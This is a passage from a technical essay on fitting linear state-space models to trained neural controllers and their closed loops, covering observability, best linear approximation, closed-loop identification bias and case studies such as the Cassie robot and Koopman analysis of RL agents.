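A state is reachable if some sequence of inputs can drive the system there from zero. Every reachable state is a combination of the columns of B, AB, …, Aⁿ⁻¹B. A state is unobservable if it produces no output when the inputs are zero, which happens when C, CA, …, CAⁿ⁻¹ all map it to zero. Removing the unreachable and unobservable directions leaves the impulse response unchanged and gives a minimal realisation, the smallest model with that response. All minimal realisations of the same response differ only by a similarity transformation. Subspace methods estimate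 a minimal model, so they omit those directions.

Redundant memories also disappear from the minimal model. If a network keeps two copies of the same memory, each with decay factor 0.9 and each supplying half of the action, the columns B = [1; 1] and AB = [0.9; 0.9] are proportional, so the minimal model has one state variable. It does not show that damage to one copy would leave half of the response intact.

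A memory that is invisible in one recording can affect the action under other conditions. In the example above, suppose the action is z₁ + z₃ + g z₂, where the gate g is 0 in ordinary operation and rises to 1 when a collision sensor fires. A recording without collisions supports the order-one model. At the first collision, the network's action depends on observations it stored in z₂ before it, and the surrogate has no variable for them.

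Exact zeros are rare in a trained network because most units connect at least weakly to everything else. In practice, invisibility is a matter of degree, because noise and the truncation of small singular values also hide memories that are only weakly linked to the inputs or outputs.

An experiment on simulated motor control shows how little a nonlinear network's output constrains its internal workings. In *Recurrent Neural Network Learning of Performance and Intrinsic Population Dynamics*, Salatiello and Giese (2020) built a 500-unit network that generates signals for eight muscles during reaching movements, then trained other recurrent networks of 100 to 500 units to imitate it. Some learned only from the muscle signals, while others also learned from the activity of between 1% and 100% of the original's units. All of them reproduced the muscle signals for new reaching directions with errors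 of at most 32.25%, but the errors were significantly larger for the networks trained on outputs alone, so matching the output during training had not led all the networks to the same solution. The smaller errors of the networks trained on internal activity don't prove that they found the original's mechanism, because earlier work with the same training algorithm found that even simple artificial target signals can improve performance.

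A part that nobody records is not necessarily invisible. Consider two units in a chain:

z₁(t+1) = 0.5 z₁(t) + z₂(t)

z₂(t+1) = 0.5 z₂(t) + o(t)

An analyst records only the first unit while white noise drives the second. Regressing z₁(t+1) on z₁(t) and o(t) gives A = 0.8 and B = 0 in a long recording. In this fitted model, the observation has no effect on the unit, and the memory has a half-life of three steps instead of one. However, the second unit's influence arrives one step late, and subspace identification can use that delay to recover both state variables and their eigenvalues of 0.5.

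Huang and colleagues found the same kind of error in simulations. They combined two update matrices with two input matrices to make four nonlinear systems, each with 20 state variables, and recorded two of the variables. They measured how well each method grouped the systems by input matrix and by update matrix, on a scale where 1 is best. Dynamic mode decomposition with control scored 0.19 for input matrices and 0.68 for update matrices, while their subspace version scored 0.83 and 0.94.

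If part of the network does not affect its recorded behaviour, the analyst has to change the experiment to detect it. Starting the network from different hidden states can reveal unreachable memories, and reading the hidden state can reveal unobservable ones. Neither is possible with recordings of behaviour alone.

### The best linear model depends on the test signal

The limits described so far apply even to a linear controller. For a nonlinear network, the fitted matrices also depend on the range of the observations, and a short calculation shows how large this effect can be.

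The simplest case is a unit without memory that passes its input u unchanged between −1 and 1 and clips anything beyond. The least-squares gain is g = E[u f(u)] / E[u²], where f is the clipping function and E denotes the average. If u is Gaussian with mean zero and standard deviation σ, its density p satisfies u p(u) = −σ² p′(u). Integrating by parts then gives

E[u f(u)] = σ² E[f′(u)]

and so g = E[f′(u)]. The slope f′ is 1 where the unit doesn't clip and 0 where it does. The best linear gain is therefore the probability of not clipping, which is 0.954 for σ = 0.5, 0.683 for σ = 1 and 0.383 for σ = 2. None of the three is wrong. Each is the best gain for one size of input, and averaging more data at that size doesn't change it.

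In a recurrent network, the same effect changes the apparent length of memory. Let

z(t+1) = 0.9 f(z(t)) + o(t)

When observations are small, the unit never clips, so its eigenvalue is 0.9 and its half-life is 6.6 steps. If white Gaussian observations give z a standard deviation of 1, the best linear update has an eigenvalue of about 0.6 and a half-life of about 1.5 steps.

Schoukens, Vaes and Pintelon (2016), in *Linear System Identification in a Nonlinear Setting*, describe a general framework for such models. The best linear approximation is the linear system G that minimises the mean squared difference between the nonlinear system's noise-free output and G's output, averaged over random inputs. With the symbols used for a controller, the action splits into three parts:

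a(t) = G o(t) + s(t) + v(t)

Here G o(t) is the response of a linear system that may have memory, v is noise, and s is the nonlinear distortion, the part of the noise-free action that G misses. The distortion is uncorrelated with the observations because G is a least-squares fit, but it isn't independent of them, since the sequence of observations determines it completely.

The best linear approximation G depends on the input's power spectrum (how its power is distributed over frequencies) and on its amplitude distribution. If the input is Gaussian with mean zero, only the odd part of the nonlinearity contributes to G. A unit that outputs u² then has a best linear gain of zero, so a controller that brakes in proportion to squared speed could appear not to brake at all. If the input isn't Gaussian, G can have memory even when the system has none. Schoukens and colleagues drive the memoryless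 function u³ with uniformly distributed noise passed through a short filter, and G depends on frequency, as it would for a system with memory, whereas with Gaussian noise it is a constant gain.

A second-order linear model was fitted at one input level to an electronic circuit that imitates a stiffening spring. It simulated the output reasonably well at that level but failed completely when the input exceeded it. In other measurements, the circuit's resonance frequency rose with the input level. The resonance frequency of an F-16's wing fell instead, because a bolted connection to a missile at the wing tip became effectively softer. A resonance frequency corresponds to the angle of a complex eigenvalue, so the eigenvalues of a fitted linear model depend on the test signal, even though they are the same in any coordinates.

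### Separating noise from nonlinear distortion

To a linear fit, s looks much like noise, but it calls for a different response. More data reduce the effect of noise, while a large distortion means that a linear model may be inadequate. Schoukens and colleagues separate the two with a random-phase multisine, a periodic signal made of many sinusoids with chosen amplitudes and random phases. The procedure has two levels of repetition:

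1. Apply the same signal for several periods and discard the beginning, where the response still depends on the starting state. Differences between the remaining periods come from noise, because the distortion repeats exactly.
2. Draw new random phases and repeat the whole measurement. Differences between the averages for each signal contain the distortion as well as the remaining noise.

Suppose the estimated gain at one frequency has a variance of 0.04 between periods, and the analyst averages two periods for each signal. Noise then contributes 0.02 to the variance between signals. If the total variance between signals is 0.50, the remaining 0.48 comes from distortion, and longer recordings of the same signal would hardly help. A network that outputs its actions without random sampling has no noise, so one period of each signal after the transient is enough.

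The frequencies in the output can also show what kind of nonlinearity is present. Squaring a cosine produces a component at twice its frequency, and cubing it produces one at three times its frequency. If the multisine contains only odd multiples of a base frequency and omits some of them, distortions from even nonlinearities appear at the even multiples, and those from odd nonlinearities appear at the omitted odd multiples. A tanh network without bias terms should show only odd distortions, since reversing the sign of all its observations reverses the sign of its actions.

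The size of the distortion helps the analyst decide whether a linear surrogate is adequate. For a diesel engine near a fixed operating point, Schoukens and colleagues found distortions about a tenth as large as the linear response and judged a linear control design still usable with model errors of up to 10%. The usual error bars misstate the uncertainty caused by the distortion because they assume that the residuals are independent of the input. In the extreme case of a memoryless function uⁿ with white Gaussian input, the true variance of the fitted gain is 2n + 1 times the calculated variance, or seven times for u³.

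*Best Linear Approximation of Nonlinear Continuous-Time Systems Subject to Process Noise* (Pintelon, Schoukens and Lataire, 2020) extends the theory to feedback and to noise that arises inside the system. The extended theory covers abrupt nonlinearities such as clipping, dead zones and relays, but excludes systems that oscillate by themselves, behave chaotically or respond to a periodic input with an output of longer period. A walking controller that generates its own rhythm would therefore fall outside the theory, even if its distortion appeared small in one test.

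### Feedback and excitation

Some recordings vary too little to determine even a linear model. For example, the cart's order-one controller and the memoryless surrogate, a = −0.01 o, fit a recording of the cart standing still equally well.

Persistent excitation rules out such recordings. Sivaranjani and colleagues call an input persistently exciting of order k if its Hankel matrix, made from k successively shifted copies of the signal, has full row rank, meaning that no copy is a linear combination of the others. A nonzero constant has order 1, a single sinusoid has order 2, and white noise has the highest order that the recording's length allows. Willems' fundamental lemma shows that, for a noise-free linear system with m inputs and n state variables, one sufficiently exciting recording of at least (m + 1)(n + L) − 1 steps determines every possible trajectory of L steps. With four observations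 as inputs, three state variables and trajectories of five steps, the minimum is 39 steps.

Feedback can prevent this even when all the signals vary. Consider a controller with one memory, whose action equals its state:

z(t+1) = A z(t) + B o(t), a(t) = z(t)

A noise-free plant without memory returns o(t) = −0.4 a(t). The recorded state then follows

z(t+1) = (A − 0.4B) z(t)

If the actions shrink by a factor of 0.7 at every step, we can infer only that A − 0.4B = 0.7. The pairs (A, B) = (0.9, 0.5) and (0.5, −0.5) fit equally well, as do infinitely many others. More data from the same loop don't help, because o is always the same multiple of z. Outside the loop, after a single observation of 1, the first controller outputs 0.5, 0.45 and 0.405, while the second outputs −0.5, −0.25 and −0.125. A surrogate with the wrong pair would match the original in this loop but could destabilise another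 plant.

Adding an independent signal r to the observation removes the ambiguity. The update becomes z(t+1) = 0.7 z(t) + B r(t), so the response to r gives B, and A − 0.4B = 0.7 then gives A. Changing the plant also works. If a second plant returns −0.1 a(t) and the actions are multiplied by 0.85 at each step, then A − 0.1B = 0.85. Together, the two equations have the single solution A = 0.9 and B = 0.5.

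Sometimes the plant's own dynamics are enough to determine A and B separately. Suppose the plant responds one step later, with o(t) = −0.4 a(t−1). Then z(t+1) depends on z(t) with coefficient A and on z(t−1) with coefficient −0.4B, and a recording that contains both of the loop's patterns of motion determines each coefficient. In *Closed-loop identification of MIMO systems*, Bazanella, Gevers and Mišković (2009) derive conditions of this kind for plants with several inputs and outputs. They show that a sufficiently complex controller guarantees a unique model of the plant, and that exciting every reference signal isn't always necessary. When the policy is the system to be identified, the complexity requirement applies to the plant.

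### Identifying a system inside its loop

Noise adds a systematic error. Suppose that a controller without memory multiplies the observation by G, with noise v added to its action, and that the plant returns the observation through a feedback gain F:

a = G o + v

o = r − F a

If Sᵣ and Sᵥ are the variances of the test signal r and the noise, regressing the action on the observation gives

(G Sᵣ − F Sᵥ) / (Sᵣ + F² Sᵥ)

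This is a special case of a formula that Schoukens and colleagues give for each frequency. Suppose G = 0.5 and F = 0.4. The estimate of G is 0.45 if the noise has a tenth of the test signal's variance, and 0.09 if the variances are equal. Without a test signal, the estimate is −1/F = −2.5, which depends only on the plant. An analyst could therefore fit a model to a controller's observations and actions and get the plant's negative inverse instead of a description of the controller.

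Real plants usually respond with a delay, which makes the problem milder. If a policy adds independent noise to each action, that noise affects only later observations, and a one-step regression on enough past observations stays unbiased. Standard subspace methods are still biased because observations late in a window contain the effects of noise from earlier in that window.

*Small Noise Analysis of Non-Parametric Closed-Loop Identification* (Abdalmoaty and Smith, 2024) compares the three main types of method for identifying a system from closed-loop data. A direct method fits the system's input and output and ignores the feedback. An indirect method estimates the whole loop's response to the test signal r, then calculates the system from it. A joint input-output method estimates how the input and output each respond to r, then divides the output's response by the input's.

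In the example, the action's response to r is G/(1 + GF) = 0.417, and the observation's is 1/(1 + GF) = 0.833. The joint method divides the first by the second and gets 0.5. The indirect method calculates 0.417 / (1 − 0.4 × 0.417), which is also 0.5, but it needs the value of F. In his lectures on system identification, Pelckmans (2010) gives the method's drawback as having to know both the test signal and the rest of the loop. With a simulated plant, one can know both exactly.

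Nonlinearity weakens these guarantees. According to *Neural Identification of Feedback-Stabilized Nonlinear Systems* (2025), direct methods work only with stable models and may miss the true system even with infinite data, because noise affects both the input and the output. *Neural Closed-Loop Identification of Nonlinear Systems with Stability and Generalization Guarantees* (2026) adds that an indirect method reduces the bias for nonlinear systems but is consistent only for linear ones.

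Strong feedback also makes the estimates less precise. Abdalmoaty and Smith show that, when noise is small, the standard deviation of the direct and indirect estimates is proportional to |1 + GF|. When GF = 9, it is ten times as large as in an experiment with the same test signal and no feedback. Recordings therefore provide the least information about the loop's parts at the frequencies where the loop controls best.

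### Taking the network out of the loop

Linköping University's *Computer Exercises in System Identification* (2023) lists the usual reasons for recording in closed loop. The plant may be unstable without feedback, the feedback may be impossible to switch off without damage, or the data may simply come from normal operation. An animal's nervous system also stays connected to its body and surroundings in most experiments. By contrast, an analyst can run a copy of a trained network without a plant. For the one-memory controller above, a single pulse then resolves the ambiguity that no amount of closed-loop data could. The first response is B = 0.5 and the second is AB = 0.45, so A = 0.9.

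If the analyst can choose any input, the fitted surrogate again depends on the test signal. Suppose that a network estimates the cart's velocity from 5[p(t) − p(t−1)] and passes the result through the clipping unit. In normal use, the position has a standard deviation of 1 but changes slowly, so the difference between successive positions has a standard deviation of only 0.1. The unit's input then has a standard deviation of 0.5, and its best linear gain is 0.954 if the signals are Gaussian. Suppose the analyst instead feeds the network white noise with the same standard deviation of 1. Each position is within the normal range, but the difference between successive positions now has a standard deviation of 1.41, which requires jumps that a real cart could not make. The unit clips most of the time, and the gain falls to 0.11. The fitted surrogate would therefore brake less than an eighth as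 hard as the network does in normal use.

The hidden state can leave its usual range in the same way. In closed loop, observations and memory depend on each other, as in the example where o is always −0.4z. Independent noise identifies the model by breaking this relationship, but it also produces combinations of observation and memory that never occur in the task. Training did not require the network to respond sensibly to these combinations, and a surrogate fitted to such data may use its few state variables to represent behaviour that the plant never elicits.

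Schoukens and colleagues recommend that part of an experiment imitate the signals the model will later be used on, while the rest supplies enough variation. With a network, an analyst can do both at once by replaying observations from ordinary episodes and adding a small independent perturbation. *Informative data*, by Gevers, Bazanella and Mišković, gives necessary and sufficient conditions for how rich such an added signal has to be. Without noise, the perturbation can be tiny. The difference between the perturbed and unperturbed runs then shows how the network responds to small changes near the states it visits. In a nonlinear network these responses vary along the episode, so a single set of matrices is an average over the chosen episodes. Slow memories can also accumulate small perturbations, and a network with a switch may change modes, so the analyst still needs to compare the hidden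 states during the test with those from ordinary use.

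## Observed behaviour: linear models of controllers and of controlled systems

Several studies have fitted linear dynamical models to the recorded behaviour of controllers other than recurrent neural networks. Fox and Boots modelled the policies of a robotic driver and a live moth. Researchers at Coventry University modelled a feedforward network that controls a simulated valve. A group at Berkeley modelled a walking robot and its feedforward policy as a single system. Researchers at Johns Hopkins University modelled simulated physics controlled by feedforward policies. The implications of each result for recurrent controllers depend on which part of the loop the model describes.

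### A slot car and a hawkmoth

Fox and Boots tested their duality between plants and policies on a slot car, a toy car that runs in a groove, on a 14-metre track. The expert was a robotic system that located the car with an overhead camera and adjusted its speed according to its position. The fitted models had no access to the camera and had to predict the expert's control signal, a number between 0 and 255, from the angular velocity measured by an inertial sensor on the car's hood. The recording lasted a little over eight minutes (5,000 steps at 10 Hz). Fox and Boots fitted the models on the first half and tested them on the second.

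Replaying a recorded lap is not enough at high speed, even though the car repeats the same circuit. The car's movement is too imprecise, and the replayed signal drifts out of step with its position.

Two of the four methods, ridge regression (a linear regression that penalises large weights) and kernel regression (a nonlinear alternative), had no internal state and predicted the next action from the preceding observation and action alone. The other two updated a state at every step. One was subspace identification of a linear model, and the other was a predictive state representation built with kernel functions, whose state is a forecast of future data. Both methods with a state predicted the held-out actions better than either regression, and the predictive state representation did much better than the subspace model. Fox and Boots give the errors only as bar charts.

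The experiment shows that more than one step of history helps. A single angular velocity can indicate that the car is in a bend, but not which bend. The experiment doesn't show that a learned state is better than a regression on, say, the last 20 observations, because the regressions used only one. The models were also tested only on one-step prediction, given the expert's real previous action, and none of the fitted policies drove the car. Fox and Boots warn that policies learned from demonstrations can steer into situations that the demonstrations never covered. They suggest having the expert label those new situations and then refitting the policy.

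The slot car also shows how a surrogate can have memory that the controller lacks. The expert saw the car's position and could have chosen the speed from that alone. The model had no camera, so it had to use its state to estimate the position from the history of turns. Even a perfect fit would have had slow eigenvalues that described the track and the sensor rather than the driver. The same would happen to a surrogate that received only some of a neural network's inputs.

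The expert in the second experiment was a hawkmoth, *Manduca sexta*, on a rigid tether. A sensor measured the moth's torque as it tried to turn left or right, and this torque rotated a virtual forest on a curved screen, which closed the loop. Each flight began at the centre of a ring of cylindrical obstacles and lasted at least 30 seconds. The models took the images as input and predicted the moth's rotation. Two flights were used for fitting and one for testing.

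Only the predictive-state model learned a reasonably good policy. Fox and Boots describe the moth's policy as nonlinear and non-Gaussian, which would explain why the linear model failed. But images are also a much larger input than one angular velocity, and two flights supply little data. One test flight is too few to tell how much the ranking would vary.

In both experiments, the nonparametric model was more accurate than the model an analyst could read. It is not a compact surrogate, because it keeps its training examples and calculates with them. It therefore grows with the data and has no small matrix A to inspect.

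### Memory that belongs to the signal path

A simulated valve controller provides a case in which the policy was a neural network. Siraskar (2020), in *Reinforcement Learning for Control of Valves*, trained a feedforward network to regulate the flow through a valve that sticks. The network received the measured flow, the error relative to the desired flow, and the error accumulated over time. To analyse the loop's stability, Siraskar fitted a transfer function to the controller's recorded input and output:

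C(s) = (0.09455 s² + 0.0005729 s + 1.609 × 10⁻⁶) / (s³ + 0.2312 s² + 0.001939 s + 1.195 × 10⁻⁷)

A transfer function describes a linear system in continuous time, and the degree of its denominator is the model order. Its poles, the roots of the denominator, correspond to the eigenvalues of A. A pole at −p contributes a memory that fades as e^(−pt), with a time constant of 1/p. Here the poles are at about −0.222, −0.00865 and −0.000062 per second, so the time constants are 4.5 seconds, just under two minutes and about four and a half hours.

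The network has no memory. If the recorded input was the tracking error, as in the usual diagram of a control loop, the slowest pole is almost certainly the error integral, which the simulation calculates before the network receives it. The other poles may partly describe the plant. The flow is an input to the network and depends on the network's earlier actions, so a model from error to action includes that path. The order of three therefore describes the whole circuit between the two measuring points, not the network's memory.

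Siraskar reports a fit of 97.15% for the plant model but does not report one for the controller model. The stability analysis, which depends on both models, gives a gain margin of 10.9 dB, so the loop's gain could rise by a factor of about 3.5 before the loop became unstable.

Other surrogates of neural policies have no state. *SINDy-RL* (2024) replaces policies with cubic polynomials of at most 55 coefficients. These approximated a simulated swimmer's policy well but did worse at reducing the drag on a cylinder in a fluid, where the network cut drag by 8.7% and the polynomial by 3.7%. The network had learned to switch between the two extremes of its output range, and the smooth polynomial had too wide a region of weak control between them. A linear state-space model would have the same difficulty with a controller that switches.

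One remedy is to let the surrogate switch as well. *Hierarchical Decomposition of Nonlinear Dynamics and Control for System Identification* (2020) uses policies that switch between five regimes to imitate trained agents. The agents had 4,545 parameters for a pendulum and 17,537 for a pole on a cart. The surrogates swung up and stabilised both systems in over 95% of attempts. This is evidence that they are faithful in closed loop, at least in task success, but it does not show whether anything in the agents' networks corresponds to the five regimes.

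*Data-Efficient Deep Reinforcement Learning for Attitude Control of Fixed-Wing UAVs* (2021) uses a simpler probe. Starting from level flight, it perturbs one input of a learned flight controller at a time and plots the response. The slopes were similar to the gains of a conventional controller, which the study gives as a reason to trust the learned one. The plots also showed that the learned controller treats its previous left and right outputs differently, although nothing in the design calls for this. The slopes describe the controller separately from the aircraft, but they apply only near level flight.

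### Cassie: the robot and its policy as one system

Li, Zeng and colleagues (2022), in *Bridging Model-based Safety and Model-free Reinforcement Learning through System Identification*, modelled the closed loop formed by Cassie, a life-size two-legged robot with 20 degrees of freedom, and the neural network that controls it. The network, trained by reinforcement learning, receives commands for forward speed, sideways speed, walking height and turning rate, and sets target positions for ten motors. The fitted models have the commands as inputs and the robot's measured speeds and height as outputs. They leave out the signals between the network and the robot.

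Neither network design was recurrent. One had two layers of 512 tanh units and received the robot's current state together with states and actions from four earlier time steps. The other added a convolutional encoder that processed the last two seconds (66 time steps).

The test signal for each command lasted 500 seconds: 200 seconds of random steps, 200 seconds of random ramps, and finally a 100-second chirp, a sine wave whose frequency rose from 0 to 1 Hz. The other three commands stayed constant. Because such commands could damage a real robot, Li and colleagues ran the experiment in a simulator, choosing a different one from that in which the network was trained.

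They looked for the simplest model that still fitted well and arrived at three poles for each command. For forward speed under the convolutional policy, the result was

Y(s) / U(s) = (0.4694 s² + 6.089 s + 8.697) / (s³ + 6.432 s² + 11.03 s + 8.274)

Setting s = 0 gives the response to a constant command, 8.697/8.274 = 1.05, so the robot walks about 5% faster than commanded. The poles are at −4.32 and −1.05 ± 0.90i, so the robot settles into a new speed with a time constant of just under a second.

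The fit percentages were 79.67% for forward speed, 55.87% for sideways speed, 85.67% for height and 65.58% for turning rate. The robot sways with every step, which lowers the scores for sideways speed and turning rate. The same two models scored 83.03% and 81.77% against measurements filtered to remove the fast oscillations, so these scores apply to the robot's average motion over a step. The unfiltered fits were similar with the short-history policy, at 78.8%, 64.22%, 86.5% and 59.03%.

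All the fitted models were stable, although the procedure allowed unstable ones. The models of the two policies differed in their zeros, the roots of the transfer function's numerator. Under the short-history policy, the models for forward and sideways speed had zeros with positive real parts, which often means that the response to a new command starts in the wrong direction. Li and colleagues recommend that planners account for this. The fitted models do not show which part of the network causes the difference.

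The height model shows how little a fitted state variable may represent. Its transfer function is

(145.9 s + 37.55) / (s³ + 46.43 s² + 161 s + 38.38)

The transfer function has a zero at s = −0.2574 and a pole at the same value to four digits. The two cancel, so a change in commanded height hardly excites this mode. Li and colleagues kept the pair because removing it worsened the fit. The extra state variable probably absorbs an offset or a mismatch at the start of the recording. If so, it is an unreachable state that improves the fit without being part of the response to commands.

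### A horizon of 2.5 milliseconds

The plotted predictions run five steps ahead on data sampled at 2 kHz, a horizon of 2.5 milliseconds. The policy's 66 time steps in two seconds imply a new action about every 30 milliseconds, so most predictions end before the network outputs another action. A walking robot's speed barely changes in 2.5 milliseconds. Even a model-free rule that repeats the latest measurement would therefore predict it well. For a sine wave of frequency f and a horizon of τ seconds, the rule's error relative to the signal is 2 sin(πfτ), so it would score 99% on a 0.6 Hz wave and 92% on a 5 Hz wave.

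Scores between 56% and 86% would be poor by that standard, but they may not measure prediction over the stated horizon. A predictor that starts from a measurement 2.5 milliseconds old should follow the robot's sway, whatever causes it. The sideways model missed the sway, and its score rose by 27 points when the filter removed the sway from the data. The model therefore seems to have made little use of the measured output. A plain transfer function would be expected to behave this way, because it has no noise model and so no rule for correcting its predictions. For such a model, common software produces nearly the same curve for prediction as for simulation. If the scores are effectively simulation scores, a fit near 80% over several minutes of varied commands is a respectable result. A comparison with the repetition rule, or an explicit simulation, would have shown whether they are.

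### Where the linear description of Cassie fails

The fit worsened when the chirp frequency exceeded about 0.6 Hz. Li and colleagues found this limit by trial and relate it to the gait. Each foot steps 1.25 times per second, and the limit is about half that rate. If the robot can adjust its speed only once per complete step cycle, it can't follow a command that varies faster than 0.625 Hz. Walking height showed no obvious limit, and the robot can change its height mid-step by bending the supporting leg. The range in which the linear model fits thus seems to depend more on the robot's legs than on the network's nonlinearity.

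Li and colleagues also tested whether the four models could operate independently. They fitted each model to a chirp in its own command, then used it to predict a recording in which a second command also followed a chirp. The table gives the fits for the convolutional policy. The diagonal shows the original fits, and the values in brackets include only the part below 0.6 Hz.

| Model for | Forward chirp | Sideways chirp | Height chirp | Turning chirp |
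|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forward speed | 82.86% | 78.81% | 66.17% | 57.98% (67.88%) |
| Sideways speed | 45.65% (69.36%) | 80.08% | 80.65% | 77.76% |
| Height | 47.85% (54.29%) | 81.12% | 83.19% | 80.11% |
| Turning rate | 53.87% (61.75%) | 79.39% | 74.5% | 83.6% |

Sideways speed, height and turning rate hardly affect one another, but forward speed affects height. When forward speed also varied, the fit of the height model fell from 83.19% to 47.85%, which means the unexplained share of variance rose from 3% to 27%. Below 0.6 Hz, that share was still 21%. Li and colleagues conclude that the system counts as decoupled for slow commands because the fits there stay above 50%, which is a generous threshold. A planner could safely treat most pairs of commands as independent, but should allow for the effect of forward speed on height.

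Linearity also depended on training. Li and colleagues compared four policies on sideways speed. One policy, partway through training at 30 million samples with a new reward, gave the worst linear fit, especially above 0.6 Hz. After 100 million samples with the same reward, a linear model gave a good fit below 0.6 Hz. Two other policies, each trained on about 400 million samples, gave similar results. Li and colleagues ask whether reinforcement learning tends to linearise the systems it controls, and suggest linearity as a sign that training has converged.

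A less surprising explanation is that these policies learned to follow commands. If a robot followed every command perfectly, its output would equal its input, which is a linear relationship even if the robot and the network are nonlinear. The fitted responses to constant commands are close to the ideal value of 1 for forward speed (1.05), height (0.98) and turning rate (0.92), but not for sideways speed (0.61). On this explanation, the loop becomes more linear as the policy improves because the robot follows commands more closely. Li and colleagues expect that the result may not apply to every system or task, and that it may apply only to systems that feedback can linearise.

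The models are little evidence about the policy's memory. The short-history network uses a history of four time steps, or about 0.12 seconds if those are steps of the policy, yet a third-order model fit the loop about as well with this network as with a two-second history. Much of the slow response can come from the robot's body, because its speed and posture carry information from one moment to the next and the network receives them in its observations.

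The linear models were still accurate enough for planning. Li and colleagues used them to steer a simulated Cassie robot around obstacles and under an arch, filtering the commands to keep them below 0.5 Hz. The planner calculated a two-second path in 0.1 to 0.2 seconds, at least five times as fast as an earlier method with a nonlinear model. In five runs from different starting conditions, the robot never hit an obstacle. Because the linear model isn't exact, the planner needed a safety margin around each obstacle, and a formal guarantee of safety would require a theory that accounts for the model's error.

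### Simulated physics under different policies

Redman (2026), in *Interpreting Reinforcement Learning Model Behavior via Koopman with Control*, fitted models with actions as inputs and the plant's states as outputs. For each task, the study used 25 agents trained with proximal policy optimisation (PPO) and 25 trained with advantage actor-critic (A2C). The policies had no memory, so each agent chose its action from the current observation alone. This was enough because the observation contained the plant's complete state.

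The tasks are standard simulations. In CartPole, the agent pushes a cart left or right to balance a pole. In Acrobot, it applies torque to the joint between two hanging links to swing the free end above a line. In LunarLander, it fires engines to land a craft between two flags. At several points in training, Redman recorded 100 trials, stacked each state with four or five delayed copies, and used dynamic mode decomposition with control to estimate A and B. Every fitted model reconstructed its data with a mean squared error below 0.01.

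Redman tracks two properties of the matrices. The first is the largest magnitude among the eigenvalues of A. If it exceeds 1, some pattern of motion grows without bound. The second is the rank of the controllability matrix [B, AB, A²B, …] divided by its maximum, which measures the fraction of the state's directions that the actions can influence. For the cart on its track, A = [1, 1; 0, 1] and B = [0; 1], so the largest eigenvalue is 1. The columns B = [0; 1] and AB = [1; 1] point in different directions, so the rank is 2 out of 2.

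In CartPole, PPO agents soon earned more reward than A2C agents, and their largest eigenvalues were closer to 1. The A2C agents' reward hardly changed during the first 1,000 epochs of training, but late in that period their largest eigenvalue began to fall and their controllability rank to rise. Redman took this as a hint that the agents were improving and trained them for another 1,000 epochs. Their reward began to rise soon after epoch 1,000 and had improved greatly by epoch 1,600. Redman suggests that the two properties can serve as hidden progress measures, a term from interpretability research for quantities that track learning before performance improves.

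The prediction came before the additional training, which makes it more convincing than a pattern found afterwards. But it's a single case among six combinations of task and algorithm. Redman compares the measures with the reward but not with simpler statistics, such as the pole's average tilt, which might have changed just as early.

Interpreting the measures also requires knowledge of the task. In both LunarLander and Acrobot, the largest eigenvalue was smaller for better agents. Redman reads this as greater stability in LunarLander but as less stability in Acrobot, because the Acrobot agent has to produce a brief, violent motion. After about 6,000 epochs of Acrobot training, PPO and A2C agents earned similar rewards but had very different controllability ranks, so the measures can distinguish behaviours that the reward doesn't.

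### Why the fitted plant changes with the policy

The laws of physics in these simulations don't change during training. Redman's explanation is that different behaviours expose different aspects of the same physics, as when a lander falls, hovers or descends. This works for a strongly nonlinear plant but is less convincing for CartPole, where a trial ends when the pole tilts by more than 12 degrees. Up to that angle, the sine term that makes the physics nonlinear differs from a straight line by less than 1%.

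The correct linear model of CartPole is therefore almost the same for every agent. With the standard settings, a small tilt grows by about 8% per step without control, so A should have an eigenvalue of about 1.08 no matter how well the agent balances the pole. The controllability rank should also stay constant, because pushing the cart affects both the cart and the pole. If these values change with training, the main cause must be how the regression divides the motion between A and B.

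A one-variable example shows how this can happen. The plant is x(t+1) = x(t) + a(t), so A = 1 and B = 1, and the policy is a(t) = −0.5 x(t). The recorded state halves at every step, and any pair (A, B) with A − 0.5B = 0.5 fits the data perfectly. Dynamic mode decomposition uses a pseudoinverse, which selects the pair with the smallest sum of squares, A = 0.4 and B = −0.2. For a weaker policy, a(t) = −0.2 x(t), it selects A = 0.77 and B = −0.15. The fitted plant looks more strongly damped under the stronger policy, although the real plant is the same in both cases and has no damping.

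Redman's agents choose between discrete actions, partly at random, so their actions aren't an exact multiple of the state, and the regression can separate A and B better than in the example. But the regression also discards weak directions in the data, and how the agent moves determines which directions are weak. Each action has its own input, which is 1 when the agent chooses it and 0 otherwise. In LunarLander, one of the four actions is to do nothing, so the controllability matrix includes a column for it.

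The two measures are best understood as summaries of the motion that the agent and the plant produce together. They can help in deciding, for example, whether to continue training. They contain no information about the agent's computation beyond its actions, since they don't use its weights or activations. Redman proposes combining this analysis with models of the activations inside recurrent agents. Huang and colleagues have fitted such models.

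### The missing test on recurrent policies

Subspace identification can fit a state-space model to a trained recurrent policy using only its recorded observations and actions. Comparing the model's eigenvalues and states with those of the network would directly test whether the model recovers the policy's internal dynamics. Searches of arXiv found no study that does this, though one may exist elsewhere.

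For linear controllers, *Imitation and Transfer Learning for LQG Control* (2023) shows that a long enough finite recording of an expert's inputs and outputs determines the controller. The resulting controller applies a fixed gain to a window of past data instead of using an internal state, so the paper does not examine what the expert's state contains.

*BoBDeLaN* (2026) analyses a trained recurrent network from its inputs and outputs. The network is an LSTM that summarises context for a model of a robot arm's torques, and it doesn't choose actions. The study used 12 runs on a real arm to estimate how strongly the LSTM responds to inputs of different frequencies. The response peaked near 5 Hz, both when measured only at the input frequency and when harmonics, which a linear system wouldn't produce, were included. The study didn't fit a state-space model, so there are no eigenvalues to compare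 with the LSTM's own.

The test would be easiest to judge on a network whose memory is linear by design. *Hidden States as Value Gradients* (Leeftink, Hinne and van Gerven, 2026) lists several recurrent architectures used in policies. Some, such as S5 and the linear recurrent unit, update their hidden state with a fixed diagonal matrix. The eigenvalues of that matrix are part of the weights, and in a single-layer policy with a linear readout, subspace identification should recover those that affect the action. In LSTMs and gated recurrent units, which are common in reinforcement learning, the rate of forgetting depends on the hidden state. The analyst would have to linearise such a network around the states it visits, and the comparison would hold only near those states.

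Even matching eigenvalues wouldn't establish what a recurrent policy's hidden state represents. The usual view is that it estimates the plant's unobserved state. Leeftink and colleagues argue that it can instead represent the co-state, which measures how the future cost would change if the plant's state changed slightly. In the linear-quadratic-Gaussian case, the co-state is h = P x̂, where x̂ is the Kalman filter's estimate and P is the matrix of the value function, which assigns each state its total future cost. The estimate and the co-state therefore differ only by a change of coordinates.

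To test which description better fits trained networks, Leeftink and colleagues examined the hidden states directly. On a nonlinear stabilisation task, most policies trained on reward alone encoded no information about the co-state beyond what a linear readout of the plant's state provides. When the training objective also rewarded a match with the co-state, nearly all policies encoded such additional information. In the linear case, an analyst with only the observations and actions could not have made this distinction, however accurate the fitted model.

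## Grey-box fits: models with an assumed structure
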